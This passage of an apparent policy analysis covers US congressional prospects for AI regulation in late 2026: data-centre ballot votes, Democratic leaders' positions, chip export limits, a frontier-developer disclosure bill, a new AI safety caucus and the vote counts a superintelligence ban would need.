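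These votes may be more useful to campaigners as an example of what makes an issue matter to voters. Residents could see how a data centre would harm them. In more than half of the places, according to Mother Jones, a citizens' petition put the question on the ballot, so nobody had to persuade a legislator first. Getting a question on a statewide ballot is harder. An Ohio campaign to ban data centres above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 valid signatures, and its proposal did not qualify for the 2026 ballot.

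### What the new Congress has promised

Democratic leaders have been much more cautious than Ansari. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, would not rule out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that in November some of the members due to chair existing committees were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction. On 1 December, Democratic senators re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one. Neither leader appears to have promised a vote on a pause or a ban.

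Jeffries and Schumer have both been firmer about chips. Jeffries supports adding restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill, as does the outgoing Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson. Schumer has promised to investigate Nvidia's leadership and the administration's dealings with the company.

Jeffries' earlier choices do not suggest that he is about to confront the industry. In December 2025 he set up a commission on AI to work "in partnership with the innovation community". Common Dreams' *Hakeem Jeffries Pilloried for Putting Pro-Industry Democrats on AI Policy Task Force* (2025) collected complaints about its leaders' ties to technology companies. One of the three co-chairs, Josh Gottheimer, is a former Microsoft executive who owns a large amount of its stock. But another, Ted Lieu, later wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, so the commission does not simply represent the companies.

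Lori Trahan's bill on frontier developers looks more likely to advance than the ban. Lau and colleagues report that she is rewriting the version she drafted with the Republican Jay Obernolte and may go ahead without him. The new text would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Heron's developer would have to disclose its plan for Heron to design the next model, but the bill as reported would not stop it from carrying out the plan.

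The House also has a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members and leaders from both parties. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. One of its chairs is Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who co-wrote the Kill Switch Act, so the caucus may be more receptive to a standby power than to a pause.

Sanders told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that he plans to introduce several AI bills in 2027 and still wants a ban on superintelligence. Even if every Democrat voted for a ban, the party would be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate. Democrats could change that rule with a simple majority, but overriding a Trump veto would still take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.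 Sanders hopes Trump will come round because, he says, the president is "a good politician" who "changes his mind every day".
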